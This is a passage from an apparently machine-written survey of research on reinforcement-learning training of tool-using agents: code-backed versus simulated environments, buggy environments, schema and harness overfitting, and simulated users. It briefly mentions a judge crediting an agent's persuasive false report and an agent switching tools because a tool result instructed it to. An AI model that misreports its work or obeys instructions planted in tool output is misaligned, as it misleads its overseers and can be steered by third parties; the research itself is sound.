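| 8B | GPT-5 simulator | 52.53 | 31.30 | 6.15 |
| 8B | EnvScaler | 36.83 | 39.39 | 5.59 |
| 8B | AWM | 65.94 | 33.45 | 11.17 |
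| 14B | none | 61.25 | 36.69 | 8.38 |
| 14B | GPT-5 simulator | 67.68 | 31.39 | 10.62 |
| 14B | AWM | 70.18 | 39.03 | 12.29 |

AWM raised all nine scores, while the simulator raised four, lowered four and left one unchanged. On MCP-Universe, however, AWM led the simulator by one of the 179 tasks at 4B, nine at 8B and three at 14B.

There are also separate benchmark scores for 36 combinations of model size and task category. AWM beat the simulator in 24, tied in four and lost in eight. The simulator scored higher on τ²-Bench's telecom tasks at 8B (29.17 against 23.47) and 14B (18.20 against 17.76), and on web search at 8B (4 against 0) and 14B (6 against 4). It also scored higher on browser tasks at 4B, on BFCLv3's multi-turn tasks at 14B, and at 4B and 8B on the hallucination category, which tests whether a model avoids tool calls it should not make. AWM's reward for correctly formatted calls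 penalised refusals, which probably lowered its scores in that category.

EnvScaler beat AWM on τ²-Bench by about six points at both model sizes, and in the hallucination category by 90.30 to 70.80 at 8B. EnvScaler derives its environments from existing tasks, which Wang and colleagues suggest may overlap with τ²-Bench.

The AWM paper attributes AWM's advantage over the simulator to consistent state, but the BFCLv3 results fit that explanation poorly. Consistency should matter most in multi-turn tasks, where one call can change what the next returns. On those tasks, AWM scored 37.99 against the simulator's 37.75 at 4B, 45.00 against 41.88 at 8B, and 51.88 against 52.38 at 14B. The big differences were in single-turn tasks. In one single-turn category at 8B, AWM scored 80.44 against the simulator's 56.35.

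The database may matter more for scoring rollouts than for producing tool results. AWM's verifier can compare the database before and after a rollout, which is impossible in a simulated world because it has no database. When Wang and colleagues kept the code-backed environments but had GPT-5 judge from the transcript alone, scores fell to about the simulator's level. The experiment therefore supports code-backed environments as a whole, but it doesn't show that consistent tool results caused the higher scores.

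The comparisons with the untrained models and EnvScaler are also weakened because every model had to reach the benchmark's tools through two general-purpose tools, which AWM's models had used throughout training. When Xu and colleagues retested the published 8B models, the untrained model scored 84.31 on BFCL's single-turn tasks, AWM 84.80 and EnvScaler 84.74. EnvScaler's score no longer collapsed, and most of AWM's gain disappeared. Averaged over four benchmarks, AWM scored 28.65, slightly below the untrained model's 29.23, while EnvScaler reached 32.72.

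Xu and colleagues' own system, EnvFactory, did best with an average of 33.40, although it used only 85 environments. On MCP-Atlas, another benchmark with real servers, EnvFactory raised the 8B model's pass rate from 5.15% to 13.75%. Most of EnvFactory's gains needed SFT before RL. With RL alone, the 8B model improved on BFCL's multi-turn tasks but fell from 32.33 to 29.08 on τ²-Bench. Each team was testing its own system against rivals, and their disagreement is a reason to treat small differences with caution.

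### What faulty environments teach

Generated code contains many mistakes. Wang and colleagues had two language models inspect 100 environments from each pipeline:

| | AWM, judged by GPT-5.1 | AWM, judged by Claude 4.5 | EnvScaler, judged by GPT-5.1 | EnvScaler, judged by Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environments with bugs | 74% | 83% | 88% | 83% |
| Bugs per environment | 4.13 | 2.70 | 1.82 | 2.21 |
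| Tasks blocked | 14.0% | 11.5% | 57.1% | 46.8% |

Many bugs affect only unusual inputs. In a manual inspection of AWM's environments, 44% of the bugs came from unhandled cases such as missing values, and another 14% came from operations that violated the database's rules. About 4% of training rollouts hit an environment error.

A blocked task is one that no agent can complete. If all 16 rollouts of such a task receive 0, training on it only wastes computation. But AWM also gives a reward of 0.1 for partial completion. If the judge gives partial credit to four of the 16 rollouts, the mean reward is 0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.043, so those four have an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. The advantages are the same when two of eight rollouts succeed completely. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between a reward of 0.1 and a reward of 1, so an impossible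 task can change the model as much as a solvable one. This may be useful if the judge gave the credit for sensible first steps, but harmful if it believed a persuasive false report.

A bug that affects only some rollouts can train the agent to avoid correct actions. If a task has two correct solutions and one uses a tool that crashes, AWM ends that rollout with a reward of 0, the same as for a failure, while the other solution receives 1. GRPO then makes the agent less likely to use a tool call that would work in the real app. Random network faults would affect both solutions equally on average, but this bug penalises the same call every time.

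Impossible tasks can also be mistaken for hard ones. In AWM's training, the 4B, 8B and 14B models never solved 27.1%, 23.7% and 28.2% of the tasks, respectively. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the tasks are hard, but if 11.5% to 14% of all tasks are blocked, roughly half of the unsolved ones may have been impossible.

The overall harm from blocked tasks is less clear. EnvScaler apparently has several times as many as AWM, yet its models did better on τ²-Bench and in the tests by Xu and colleagues. The two judges may have overcounted blocked tasks. EnvScaler's reward may also limit the harm, because it is the share of a task's checks that pass, so an agent can still learn from a task with five checks if one of them can never pass. To test its environments before training, EnvScaler has one model make 100 calls and another check the results, then discards any environment with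 a pass rate below 85%. But those tests cover individual tools, and a task can be impossible even if every tool works.

Running a solution to the whole task is a more direct safeguard. *Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym* (Du, Gong and colleagues, 2026) turns programming problems into environments whose tools are pieces of the original solution. A language model writes ten programs that try to solve the problem with those tools, and the environment is kept only if at least one passes every test. More than 13,000 environments remained after this and later filters.

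In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026) also have a model write a solution for each task. They keep the task if the verifier rejects the starting state and accepts the state after the solution runs. The first condition removes tasks that an agent could pass by doing nothing. The second shows that the tools can reach the goal. But the solution program can read the whole database, so an agent that must find a customer's identifier through the tools might still get stuck.

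### Training in simulated worlds

A developer who copies a service in code needs to know its rules and have realistic data. Outsiders may have neither for a company's internal system. A language model can instead simulate the service using a description of its tools and whatever its training data included about similar systems.

*Simulate to Generalize* (Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach furthest. Its pipeline, SimSAT, starts from the names of twelve fields, such as finance and travel. Language models then invent 65 apps with 1,062 tools, but none of the tools is implemented in code. One copy of GLM-5.1 acts as the agent, and another acts as the simulator, which writes the tool results. The simulator receives the tool's description and arguments, the task, a virtual user's details, and the earlier calls to the same app with their results. Ordinary code rejects calls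 with missing arguments and checks the format of each reply. A further model call checks the reply against the history.

In one example, the agent has to remove every item over $20 from a food-delivery basket. The simulator makes up the basket's five items only when the agent asks to see them. The agent removes a steak and a salmon dish, and the next view shows the other three items. The arithmetic is correct to the cent, and the sales tax stays at 8.5% throughout.

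SimSAT produced 13,506 accepted rollouts, which Lee and colleagues used for SFT, not RL. They tested the trained models on AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps, and OfficeBench, a set of office tasks. Neither benchmark's apps appeared in training. As a control, they repeated the whole procedure with a stateless simulator that received only the current call.

| Model | Training data | AppWorld, normal | AppWorld, challenge | OfficeBench, two apps | OfficeBench, three apps |
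|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | none | 20.2 | 7.8 | 63.2 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | stateless simulator | 53.4 | 40.6 | 58.4 | 42.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | SimSAT | 56.6 | 43.7 | 78.2 | 48.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | none | 25.2 | 15.4 | 68.6 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | stateless simulator | 58.7 | 45.1 | 71.8 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | SimSAT | 74.5 | 65.4 | 79.2 | 60.0 |

Giving the simulator the history improved the results for all seven models on all four test sets. On AppWorld, though, the stateless simulator produced most of the gain, and consistent state added another 3 to 27 points. Much of what the models learned was probably how a stronger model approaches such tasks, since GLM-5.1 itself scored 86.5 and 81.9 on AppWorld.

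Code-backed data has since produced higher scores. After training on data from Szot and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B reached 83.3 and 77.0 on AppWorld. But they generated 458,752 tasks, about 34 times the number of SimSAT rollouts, and trained on the data four times. With 32,768 tasks, their best mixture scored 56.2 on the challenge set, below SimSAT's 65.4. The teacher models also differed, and only SimSAT's tasks could span several apps. The comparison shows that simulated data can compete with a larger amount of code-backed data, but with so many differences it doesn't establish which source is better.

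According to Lee and colleagues, SynthAgent's simulator stores its reply to each call within a task and returns the same reply whenever the agent repeats the call, even if a write has since changed the correct answer. In their tests, models trained on SynthAgent's data mostly did worse on AppWorld than before training.

*Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) uses a free 8B model to simulate both the tools and the user. The paper argues that when an agent is learning to use a weather service, it matters little whether the reported rain in Seattle is real, because the agent needs to learn to choose the right tool, pass the right city and date, and answer in line with the result. It also cites ZeroSearch, whose agents did about as well with a 7B model in place of a real search engine, and sometimes better with a 14B one.

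That argument works for search and weather tools, where the agent's calls change nothing. It is weaker for the invoice task. A simulator can generate the contents of /archive, but it must then determine whether `move` has overwritten one of those files and keep its later outputs consistent with the result.

### Whether invented state holds together

A common objection to simulated worlds is that they contradict themselves during long tasks. Lee and colleagues tested this by having another model check 26,716 simulated results from 1,000 successful SimSAT rollouts. It accepted 96.0% of them, rejecting about one per rollout. For the 469 calls whose correct result depended on an earlier write, it accepted 88.7%. If errors are independent, a task that needs five such results has a 55% chance that all five are correct. The objection is therefore justified, although SimSAT's results show that training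 can succeed despite this error rate.

A simulated world can also be internally consistent and still be wrong. In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an agent complete tasks in simulations of two text games, ALFWorld (household chores) and SciWorld (science experiments), then replayed its actions in the real games. The experiment tested the simulators and involved no training.

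| Game | Simulator | Success in the real game | Success in the simulation | Success when replayed in the real game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | prompted model | 93% | 97% | 3% |
| ALFWorld | Trace2Env | 93% | 88% | 85% |
| SciWorld | prompted model | 85% | 92.5% | 45% |
| SciWorld | Trace2Env | 85% | 87.5% | 60% |

In one ALFWorld task, the agent used the command `put` to place a box of tissues. The real game does not support that command, but the prompted model reported that the box was in place and kept its later outputs consistent with that error. The agent then finished the task in a state that the real game had never reached. A check for contradictions would not flag such a rollout, and RL would reinforce `put`.

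The 3% figure somewhat overstates the problem. A replay runs a fixed list of actions, so one rejected command can ruin everything after it, whereas an agent in the real game could have noticed the error and tried something else. SimSAT also gives its simulator a full description of each tool, which should prevent many mistakes about which commands exist but offers less protection against mistakes about what a valid command does.

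Long and colleagues' system, Trace2Env, narrows the gap by moving part of the simulation out of the model's context. It extracts rules and examples from recordings of the real system (40 successful rollouts for ALFWorld) and keeps a separate record of the current state. For each call, a language model proposes a result and a list of state changes, and ordinary code checks the changes before saving them. In the tissue-box task, Trace2Env correctly reported that nothing had happened. The agent then checked what it was carrying, asked the game for help and found the valid command, `move`. Trace2Env still depends on these recordings, and its simulator can only guess at behaviour they do not show.

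## Tool calls as actions: does the agent learn the task or the interface?

The agent that wrote `put` for the tissue box had the right plan but used the wrong command. Training on tool calls teaches an agent both what to do and how to write it for one particular set of tools. A high reward doesn't show which of the two the agent has learned. The difference matters once the agent has to use tools with different names or argument formats.

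### One action, several schemas

Many different tool schemas can offer the same set of actions. Suppose an agent in an online shop has to switch order 1182 to express delivery. The table shows an ordinary tool for changing orders and three rewritten versions.

| Schema | What the agent writes |
|---|---|
| Original | `modify_order(order=1182, delivery="express")` |
| Merged: one tool covers all operations on orders | `orders(operation="modify_order", order=1182, delivery="express")` |
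| Split: the delivery method is part of the tool's name | `modify_order_delivery_express(order=1182)` |
| Transaction: the change takes effect only at the last call | `begin_modify_order()`, which returns the identifier t7, then `set_order(t7, 1182)`, `set_delivery(t7, "express")` and `commit(t7)` |

All four versions change the same field of the same record. An agent that has learned how to change orders should be able to use any of them once it has read the schema.

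Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, tested whether agents do. They call a difference in success between equivalent schemas "schema bias", and they wrote nine operators that rewrite a schema automatically:

- Two operators move the boundaries between tools, by merging or splitting them.
- Four change how a single tool looks. They pack its arguments into one object, rename it, delete its descriptions or reorder its arguments.
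- Three spread one action over several calls. One is the transaction. Another makes the agent exchange a value, such as the name of a room, for an identifier before using it. The last hides the tools until the agent asks for a list.

Ordinary code translates each rewritten call back into the original call and runs it, so the environment stays the same. The 2,748 tasks involve simulated thermostats, calendars, car controls and similar devices, and each requires one to six original calls. An attempt succeeds only if the agent takes exactly the right actions with the right arguments. If a call does not fit the schema, the agent receives an error message and can try again.

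Nine open models attempted the tasks with 32 schemas, and two closed models, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, attempted them with 13. Success ranged from 0% to 97% depending on the schema alone. No schema was best for every model. Even the two closed models' success rates varied by 32 percentage points.

Merging all the tools of a domain into one lowered the open models' scores by a median of 19 points, while splitting them into as many as ten times the original number lowered scores only slightly. Many of the failures came from calling the tool incorrectly rather than from choosing the wrong action. Older models often called a tool such as `set_thermostat` directly, although the merged schema offered that name only as a value of its `operation` argument. When Liu and colleagues repeated the tests and executed such calls instead of rejecting them, scores rose by far the most with the merged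 schema.

Scores also depend on how a merged tool takes its arguments. Putting them into one nested object lowered every model's score by 19 to 73 points. The Qwen3.5 models lost less than 7 points with a flat list of arguments, but fell to between 20% and 25% with the nested object. Gemma-4-12B, however, scored zero with the flat list. Changing the appearance of a single unmerged tool made little difference to most models' scores.

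The schemas that spread an action over several calls caused the largest losses. They let the agent achieve the same things as the original schema, but they make the task longer. If an agent gets each call right with probability 0.95, a task with three actions succeeds 86% of the time when each action takes one call and 54% when each takes four. Some of the loss therefore probably comes from length rather than from an unfamiliar form. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because exchanging a value for an identifier also adds a call, and the models that could handle that extra call did at least as well as with the original schema.

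The same weaknesses appeared when Liu and colleagues rewrote the tools of four existing benchmarks. On τ²-Bench's retail tasks, full merging lowered Qwen3.5-27B's score by 30 points. On BFCL, Qwen3-4B's score fell from 33% to 3% or less with four of the rewritten schemas. These tests were harsher than the main ones because the software dropped invalid calls without an error message, so the agent had no chance to correct itself.

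The schema also determines how much the agent can learn from each task. Qwen3-4B succeeded on 77% of tasks with the original schema and on 7% when it had to ask for the list of tools. If every task had the average success rate, all eight rollouts in a GRPO group would have the same outcome about 12% of the time in the first case and 56% in the second, and groups with identical outcomes provide no learning signal. An environment builder can compare schemas on a small sample of tasks. Running about 100 of the environment's own tasks with each schema ranked the schemas almost as well as running all 2,748, with a rank correlation of 0.81.

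### What training repairs

Liu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B on 2,000 requests, using either SFT or GRPO. They trained with each method on the original schema alone and on a rotation of seven schemas. The table gives success rates (%) for six of the twelve schemas they tested. The "merged by class" schema covers all 168 operations with twelve tools.

| Schema at test time | Untrained | SFT, original schema | SFT, seven schemas | RL, original schema | RL, seven schemas |
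|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77 | 79 | 69 | 82 | 81 |
| Fully merged | 36 | 47 | 70 | 47 | 79 |
| Merged by class | 66 | 40 | 66 | 71 | 71 |
| Values exchanged for identifiers | 77 | 64 | 73 | 83 | 88 |
| Transaction | 28 | 18 | 51 | 30 | 62 |
| Tools listed on request | 7 | 2 | 74 | 13 | 75 |

SFT on the original schema slightly improved performance on that schema but lowered performance on another by 26 points. RL on the original schema caused no such drop, but performance on the difficult schemas remained poor. Both methods fixed this for a difficult schema only when the training data included that schema.

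Some of the bias can be removed without training. Adding one sentence to the prompt explaining how to make calls raised the success rate from 7% to 52% when tools were listed on request, and from 36% to 64% with the fully merged schema. The added sentence had little effect for transactions.

The repair also generalizes narrowly. In a further SFT experiment, the gains carried over to new combinations of the trained changes and to close relatives, such as a finer split of the same argument, but not to kinds of change absent from training. On the four existing benchmarks, RL with several schemas raised scores by an average of only 3 points for the trained schemas and 0.3 for the others. Varying the schema therefore seems to prepare an agent for known interfaces, but there is little evidence that it makes an agent good at reading new ones.

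The RL environment had to reject invalid calls. If it accepts a call to a nonexistent tool because the intention is clear, the agent gets the same reward for the wrong form as for the right one. Training also had to omit the KL penalty, a common term that keeps the model close to its initial state.

### Separating the two kinds of competence

An agent has to adapt to its harness as well as its tool schema. *Learning What vs. Learning How* therefore distinguishes task competence (the knowledge and reasoning needed to solve a task) from interface competence (the ability to carry out a solution through a given harness).

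In the paper's SFT experiments, a teacher model, Qwen3-32B, attempts each task through several harnesses, and Qwen3-4B learns from the successful rollouts. On BFCL's multi-turn tasks, the harnesses offer the same tools, state and verifier, and differ mainly in whether the model writes a call in its built-in function-calling format, as a JSON object or as a line resembling Python.

| Trained on rollouts in | Function calls | JSON | Python-style |
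|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 44.6% | 33.5% | 28.2% |
| function calls only | 53.8% | 0.1% | 14.2% |
| JSON only | 23.4% | 47.7% | 30.7% |
| Python-style only | 31.5% | 33.8% | 47.7% |
| all three | 60.2% | 50.2% | 49.1% |

Training the agent only with function calls reduced its success rate with JSON calls to almost zero, even though the files, tools and goals were the same. But JSON and Python-style calls are both plain text that the harness parses, and training on one did not reduce success with the other.

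The model trained on all three formats was also trained on more rollouts, which could explain its better scores. A control on MedAgentBench, a benchmark that uses simulated hospital records, kept the number of rollouts equal. Before training, the model scored 3.7% when it had to work through a terminal. It scored 0% after 150 rollouts with function calls and 12.4% after 150 rollouts drawn from three harnesses.

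A score of 0.1% could mean that the model has forgotten how to solve the tasks or that it can no longer write a valid call. To tell these apart, the paper introduces harness rehearsal, which trains the model on exercises whose instructions spell out every step. In one exercise, the agent lists a folder and creates a file named after the first entry. Because the model has nothing to work out, it practises using the harness but learns very little about solving real tasks. Only rollouts that pass the verifier become training data.

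The main experiment combines rehearsal with ordinary demonstrations in a 2×2 design. The target harness uses function calls. The model either does or doesn't see solved tasks in the other two formats, and either does or doesn't rehearse with function calls. These are its success rates with function calls on BFCL's multi-turn tasks:

| | No rehearsal | Rehearsal |
|---|---|---|
| No solved tasks | 44.6% | 32.5% |
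| Solved tasks in other formats | 8.5% | 58.8% |

Training only on solved tasks in other formats lowered the model's score by 36.1 points, and rehearsal alone lowered it by 12.1. Combining the two raised it by 14.2 points, whereas it would have fallen close to zero if the effects had simply added up. The resulting score was slightly higher than the 55.2% the model reached after training on solved tasks with function calls. The model had evidently learned something about the tasks from the other formats, but could not use it until it had practised the target format.

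The untrained model could already use function calls fairly well, so rehearsal mostly restores an ability that the other training had damaged. On MedAgentBench in a terminal, however, the untrained model could barely operate the harness and scored 3.7%. It scored 2.0% after training on solved tasks from other harnesses, 9.5% after rehearsal, and 34.4% after both. On Reasoning Gym, a set of generated puzzles, the combination raised success from 18.0% to 37.0%, about half of the gain from training directly on solved tasks in the target harness.

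Rehearsal requires an available model that can already operate the target harness. The model that produced the rehearsal rollouts had already trained on that harness. Rehearsal can also do the same kind of damage as other narrow training. Rehearsing only function calls reduced success in JSON to zero.

The harness seems to affect which tasks a model can solve as well as how many. Before any training, Qwen3-32B failed in the best harness on 17% of the MedAgentBench tasks that it solved in at least one harness. It had only one attempt per task in each harness, so luck accounts for some of these cases.

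### Does reinforcement learning on one harness overfit?

Three sources appear to disagree about whether training ties an agent to its harness. *Orchard* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which describes an open framework for training agents, reports severe dependence on the training harness: its models scored between 53.5% and 57.9% with that harness and between 19.0% and 28.0% with another. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), on a coding model from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, states that RL with a single fixed harness makes a model overfit to that harness. *Learning What vs. Learning How* finds that RL with one harness, unlike SFT, does little harm to performance with others.

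It helps to sort the results by training method. Where the table shows two numbers with an arrow, the first is the untrained model.

| Result | Method | Score on the training interface | Score on another interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, coding harnesses | almost certainly SFT | 53.5–57.9% | 19.0–28.0% |
| *Learning What vs. Learning How*, function calls and JSON on BFCL | SFT | 44.6 → 53.8% | 33.5 → 0.1% |
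| *Learning What vs. Learning How*, text commands and function calls on MedAgentBench | RL | 36.1 → 59.8% | 24.3 → 25.1% |
| Liu and colleagues, original schema and merged by class | SFT | 77 → 79% | 66 → 40% |
| Liu and colleagues, original schema and merged by class | RL | 77 → 82% | 66 → 71% |
| Wang and colleagues, matching and non-matching history on τ²-Bench | RL | 22.57% | 9.35% |

Orchard's comparison almost certainly concerns SFT. Peng and colleagues collected demonstrations through two harnesses, OpenHands and mini-swe-agent, to study how the choice affects training, but they ran RL only through mini-swe-agent. Their result is therefore compatible with the finding that RL does little harm. The schema study supports the same conclusion with different tasks and a different kind of interface change.

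A plausible reason for the difference is that SFT trains the model to reproduce every token of a rollout it didn't generate, including any quirks of the harness. GRPO only makes some of the model's own attempts more likely than others. If all the attempts already use the correct format, the format doesn't affect their advantages.

The comparison in *Learning What vs. Learning How* is not entirely fair to SFT, however. SFT also trained the model to predict the harness's own text, such as tool results, while RL trained it only on its own output. The RL runs were also short, with 12 to 15 updates at a tenth of SFT's learning rate. But RL improved the model more on the training harness than SFT did (to 59.8%, against 45.8%), so RL can't have preserved performance on the other harnesses just by changing the model too little. It is unknown whether that performance would hold after hundreds of updates.

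KAT-Coder's claim does concern RL, so the difference in method is not a reason to dismiss it. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* describes three forms of overfitting. A model may make more formatting errors when the tool-call protocol changes, behave worse when the history is laid out differently, or fail to plan when the harness no longer includes cues for when to reflect and stop. The report does not compare training on one harness with training on several, so its account is best read as the team's experience of training such models.

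Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "overfit" means. It can mean that training on one harness makes the model worse on others, or that the gains don't carry over to them. *Learning What vs. Learning How* reports RL runs with little decline on other harnesses, but a good deal of the gain didn't carry over, which KAT-Coder's team would have reason to call overfitting. On MedAgentBench, training with text commands raised the model's score by 23.7 points when it was tested with text commands, 0.8 with function calls, and nothing in a terminal. The gain was 7.1 points with XML tags, which are closer to text commands.

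The same distinction applies to Orchard, because a gap between two harnesses doesn't show what the model could do before training. Without further training, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking resolves 22.0% of SWE-bench Verified issues through OpenHands. If Orchard started from a similar model, a score of 19.0% to 28.0% on the second harness suggests that the training failed to carry over rather than that it made the model worse.

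RL does appear to have hurt the agent in one experiment. Harnesses often cut old messages from a long history, and Wang and colleagues, who built the Agent World Model environments, tested agents whose histories were cut differently in training and in use. On τ²-Bench, success fell from 22.57% to 9.35% when the two did not match, which is below the untrained model's 15.83%. A change in what the model sees may be more harmful than a change in how it writes a call, because the agent gets an error message when it writes a call badly but no signal that its history is arranged differently. Part of the drop may also come from the changed history itself, which could hurt an untrained model too.

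On balance, the difference between SFT and RL explains most of the conflict between Orchard and *Learning What vs. Learning How*, but it doesn't explain KAT-Coder's claim. A team that trains with RL on a single harness is at less risk of overfitting to it than one that uses SFT, but it still shouldn't expect its gains to appear on other harnesses.

### Training with several harnesses

KAT-Coder's team varies the harness during RL. It uses mini-swe-agent, which has a simple loop and never shortens the history, and more complex harnesses such as Claude Code, Codex and OpenHands. The mix is chosen so that training covers differences found in real use, namely the tool-call protocol, how history is handled and how much planning the harness imposes. The team also rewrites tool names, argument conventions and output formats in its training data, but keeps the tests that decide success the same.

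Adding a commercial harness to a training system is difficult because the harness exchanges text with the model, while RL has to adjust the probabilities of the exact tokens the model produced. The same text can be split into tokens in more than one way, so tokenizing it again may not recover the originals. In rollouts of around 200 turns, KAT-Coder's team found such mismatches in about 40% of samples. The team placed a server between the harness and the model that records the original tokens and lets the training system treat any harness as a black box.

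Most of the evaluation runs in Claude Code, one of the training harnesses, so the published scores provide little evidence of how well KAT-Coder performs in a harness it was not trained on.

*Learning What vs. Learning How* tests this directly. It starts with a model that had already learned three harnesses through SFT, then compares RL on one harness with RL on all three, using the same total number of rollouts. On MedAgentBench with function calls, the model trained on all three scored 85.7%, while the one trained only in a terminal scored 66.9%. Training on all three also raised success on an XML harness not used in training from 71.8% to 78.0%. On Reasoning Gym, training on one harness and training on all three gave similar results.

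SFT may not need an even mixture of harnesses to avoid the worst failures on unfamiliar ones. In Orchard's data for software engineering, only about 11% of the 107,185 rollouts came from OpenHands, and nearly all the rest came from mini-swe-agent. The resulting model resolved 62.1% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified through OpenHands and 64.3% through mini-swe-agent. Through Kimi-CLI, which was not in the training data, it resolved 45.0%, about 19 points less than through mini-swe-agent. Peng and colleagues contrast this with OpenSWE-32B, which fell from 62.4% on its own harness to 3.6% on Kimi-CLI, and with Scale-SWE, which produced no valid output outside its own harness. Those models differ in more than the number of harnesses they were trained on, so the contrast only suggests that the mixture helped.

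Changing the harness can also improve performance. Peng and colleagues trained a personal assistant on about 200 synthetic tasks, then moved it to a stronger harness, ZeroClaw, without further training. The share of tasks it solved at least once in three attempts rose from 59.6% to 73.9%.

### When the order of steps changes

Renaming a tool leaves the solution to a task unchanged, but real systems also change in ways that make the old solution wrong. For example, an agent may have always looked up a customer first and used the customer number to find the order. After an update, it must search for the order first to get the number that the customer search needs. The tools keep their names, and the documentation describes the new sequence. An agent that has learned to read the documentation should adapt.

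Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested reversed dependencies of this kind in a controlled environment with questions about places and calculations. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with SFT and with GRPO on 6,050 examples. Both models succeeded far less often when the dependency was reversed, and in many of the failures they still followed the old order.

In other tests, the RL model adapted better. When Lv and colleagues added one tool that combined the functions of several, the RL model used it instead of repeating the familiar sequence. It also switched tools when a tool result contained an instruction to do so, whereas the SFT model tended to treat the message as confirmation and continue with its plan. The RL model was also less easily misled by tool names, which matters because agents encounter misleading and duplicate tools in deployment.

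RL's failure on reversed dependencies is understandable given the reward. If the order never varies during training, an agent that memorises it earns the same reward as one that reads the documentation every time, so GRPO does not favour reading over memorising. SFT has the same problem because every demonstration follows the same order.

The SFT figures suggest that training made the model worse at handling a reversed dependency. The reversal lowered the untrained model's success rate by 8.5 points and the SFT models' by 28.0 to 39.9 points, depending on how long they had trained. Lv and colleagues measured each drop against the same model's success rate with the original dependency, so the untrained model's drop may also have been smaller because it started from a lower rate.

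Altering 30% of the training examples reduced the loss after the longest training run from 28.0 points to 9.8. Some alterations renamed tools and reworded their descriptions, some inserted unexpected results, and some added errors the agent could not recover from. Changing only the names and descriptions reduced the loss to 10.6, even though these examples contained no reversed dependencies.

Liu and colleagues found that training with varied schemas doesn't help with new kinds of change. This seems to conflict with Lv and colleagues' result, but the two experiments address different problems. Lv and colleagues reduced a trained model's performance loss to roughly what it had been before training, which required only that the model keep reading the descriptions. Liu and colleagues wanted the model to use schemas it had failed with from the start, which required practice with those schemas.

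## Simulated users and worlds that change by themselves

In the invoice task, the files stay where they are until the agent moves them, and the instruction contains everything the agent will be told. In real work, a customer may forget to give the order number, or an email may arrive while the agent is still working out what to do. Builders simulate the customer by having a language model play the user, and they simulate the email's arrival by adding a clock and a schedule of events.

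### A user who holds part of the task

The best-known design comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). The agent works in customer service for a shop or an airline. It has a document that sets out the company's rules and tools that read and change a database. A language model plays the customer, with an instruction that the agent can't see. The simulated customer sees the conversation but not the agent's tool calls. In one task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money. The agent has to learn all this by talking to her.

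The environment is therefore code-backed for tool calls and model-simulated for conversation, so the same message can get a different reply each time.

A rollout earns a reward of 1 if the final database matches the one prepared in advance and the agent has told the customer any facts she needed. This works only if each task has a single correct outcome. If the simulated customer's instructions left out the payment method, she might choose a credit card in one rollout and PayPal in the next. Yao and colleagues rewrote the instructions until they found no such ambiguities, and ran each shop task more than 40 times to find faulty tasks.

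In τ-bench the customer can only talk. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) adds a telecom company whose customers can also act. The agent's tools change the company's records, and the customer's tools operate a simulated phone. If the phone has no mobile data, the agent can enable roaming, but it has to ask the customer to turn off flight mode. Barres and colleagues describe this as a decentralised POMDP, in which the agent and the customer have their own actions and observations but share one state and one reward.

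Success fell by 18% for GPT-4.1 and 25% for o4-mini when the agent had to guide a customer instead of controlling all the tools itself. The agent working alone also received a summary of the problem and the criteria for success, so communication may not explain the whole drop.

Giving the customer tools also made the simulation more reliable. A simulated phone supplies facts that the language model would otherwise have to invent or remember. Human reviewers found mistakes by the simulated user in 47% of airline conversations and 40% of shop conversations, but only 16% of telecom conversations, where the customer had tools. Mistakes that made the task impossible occurred in 13% of airline, 12% of shop and 6% of telecom conversations.

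### Training with a simulated user

A training step runs as it does without a user, except that the system also loads the hidden instruction and the simulated user starts the conversation. At each turn, the agent either calls a tool or writes a message, which the simulated user answers. The conversation ends when the simulated user writes a stop marker or the agent reaches a turn limit.

*MUA-RL* (2025) follows this recipe, with a short preparatory training phase before GRPO. On τ-bench, τ²-bench and two other benchmarks, the resulting models scored higher than both the original models and the versions that had only the preparatory phase. Training with a simulated user can therefore improve scores, but the τ benchmarks also test models with a simulated user.

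### How simulated customers differ from people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated customers with real people. In the study, 451 participants played the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks, with three conversations per task, and 31 language models played the same customers. The agent, always GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models, reaching up to 77.8%.

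The simulated customers were more polite and more talkative than people, as these shares of user messages show:

| Messages that | People | GPT-4o as the customer |
|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| propose a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o answered in full sentences, added that it didn't remember the order number, and later named the order, the item and the refund method in a single message. The person needed eight turns, compared with three for GPT-4o.

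Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated users create an "easy mode" for agents. They are probably right, but some of the gap of up to 14 points may come from the scoring. A participant can stray from the script and be satisfied with an outcome that doesn't match the prepared database. Participants judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that received a reward of 0, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that received a reward of 1. The study screened out poor role-playing, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

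More capable models were not reliably better at simulating customers. On a 100-point index of similarity to people, groups of participants scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. GPT-4o scored 71.2, and the stronger Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation did no better than the general ones.

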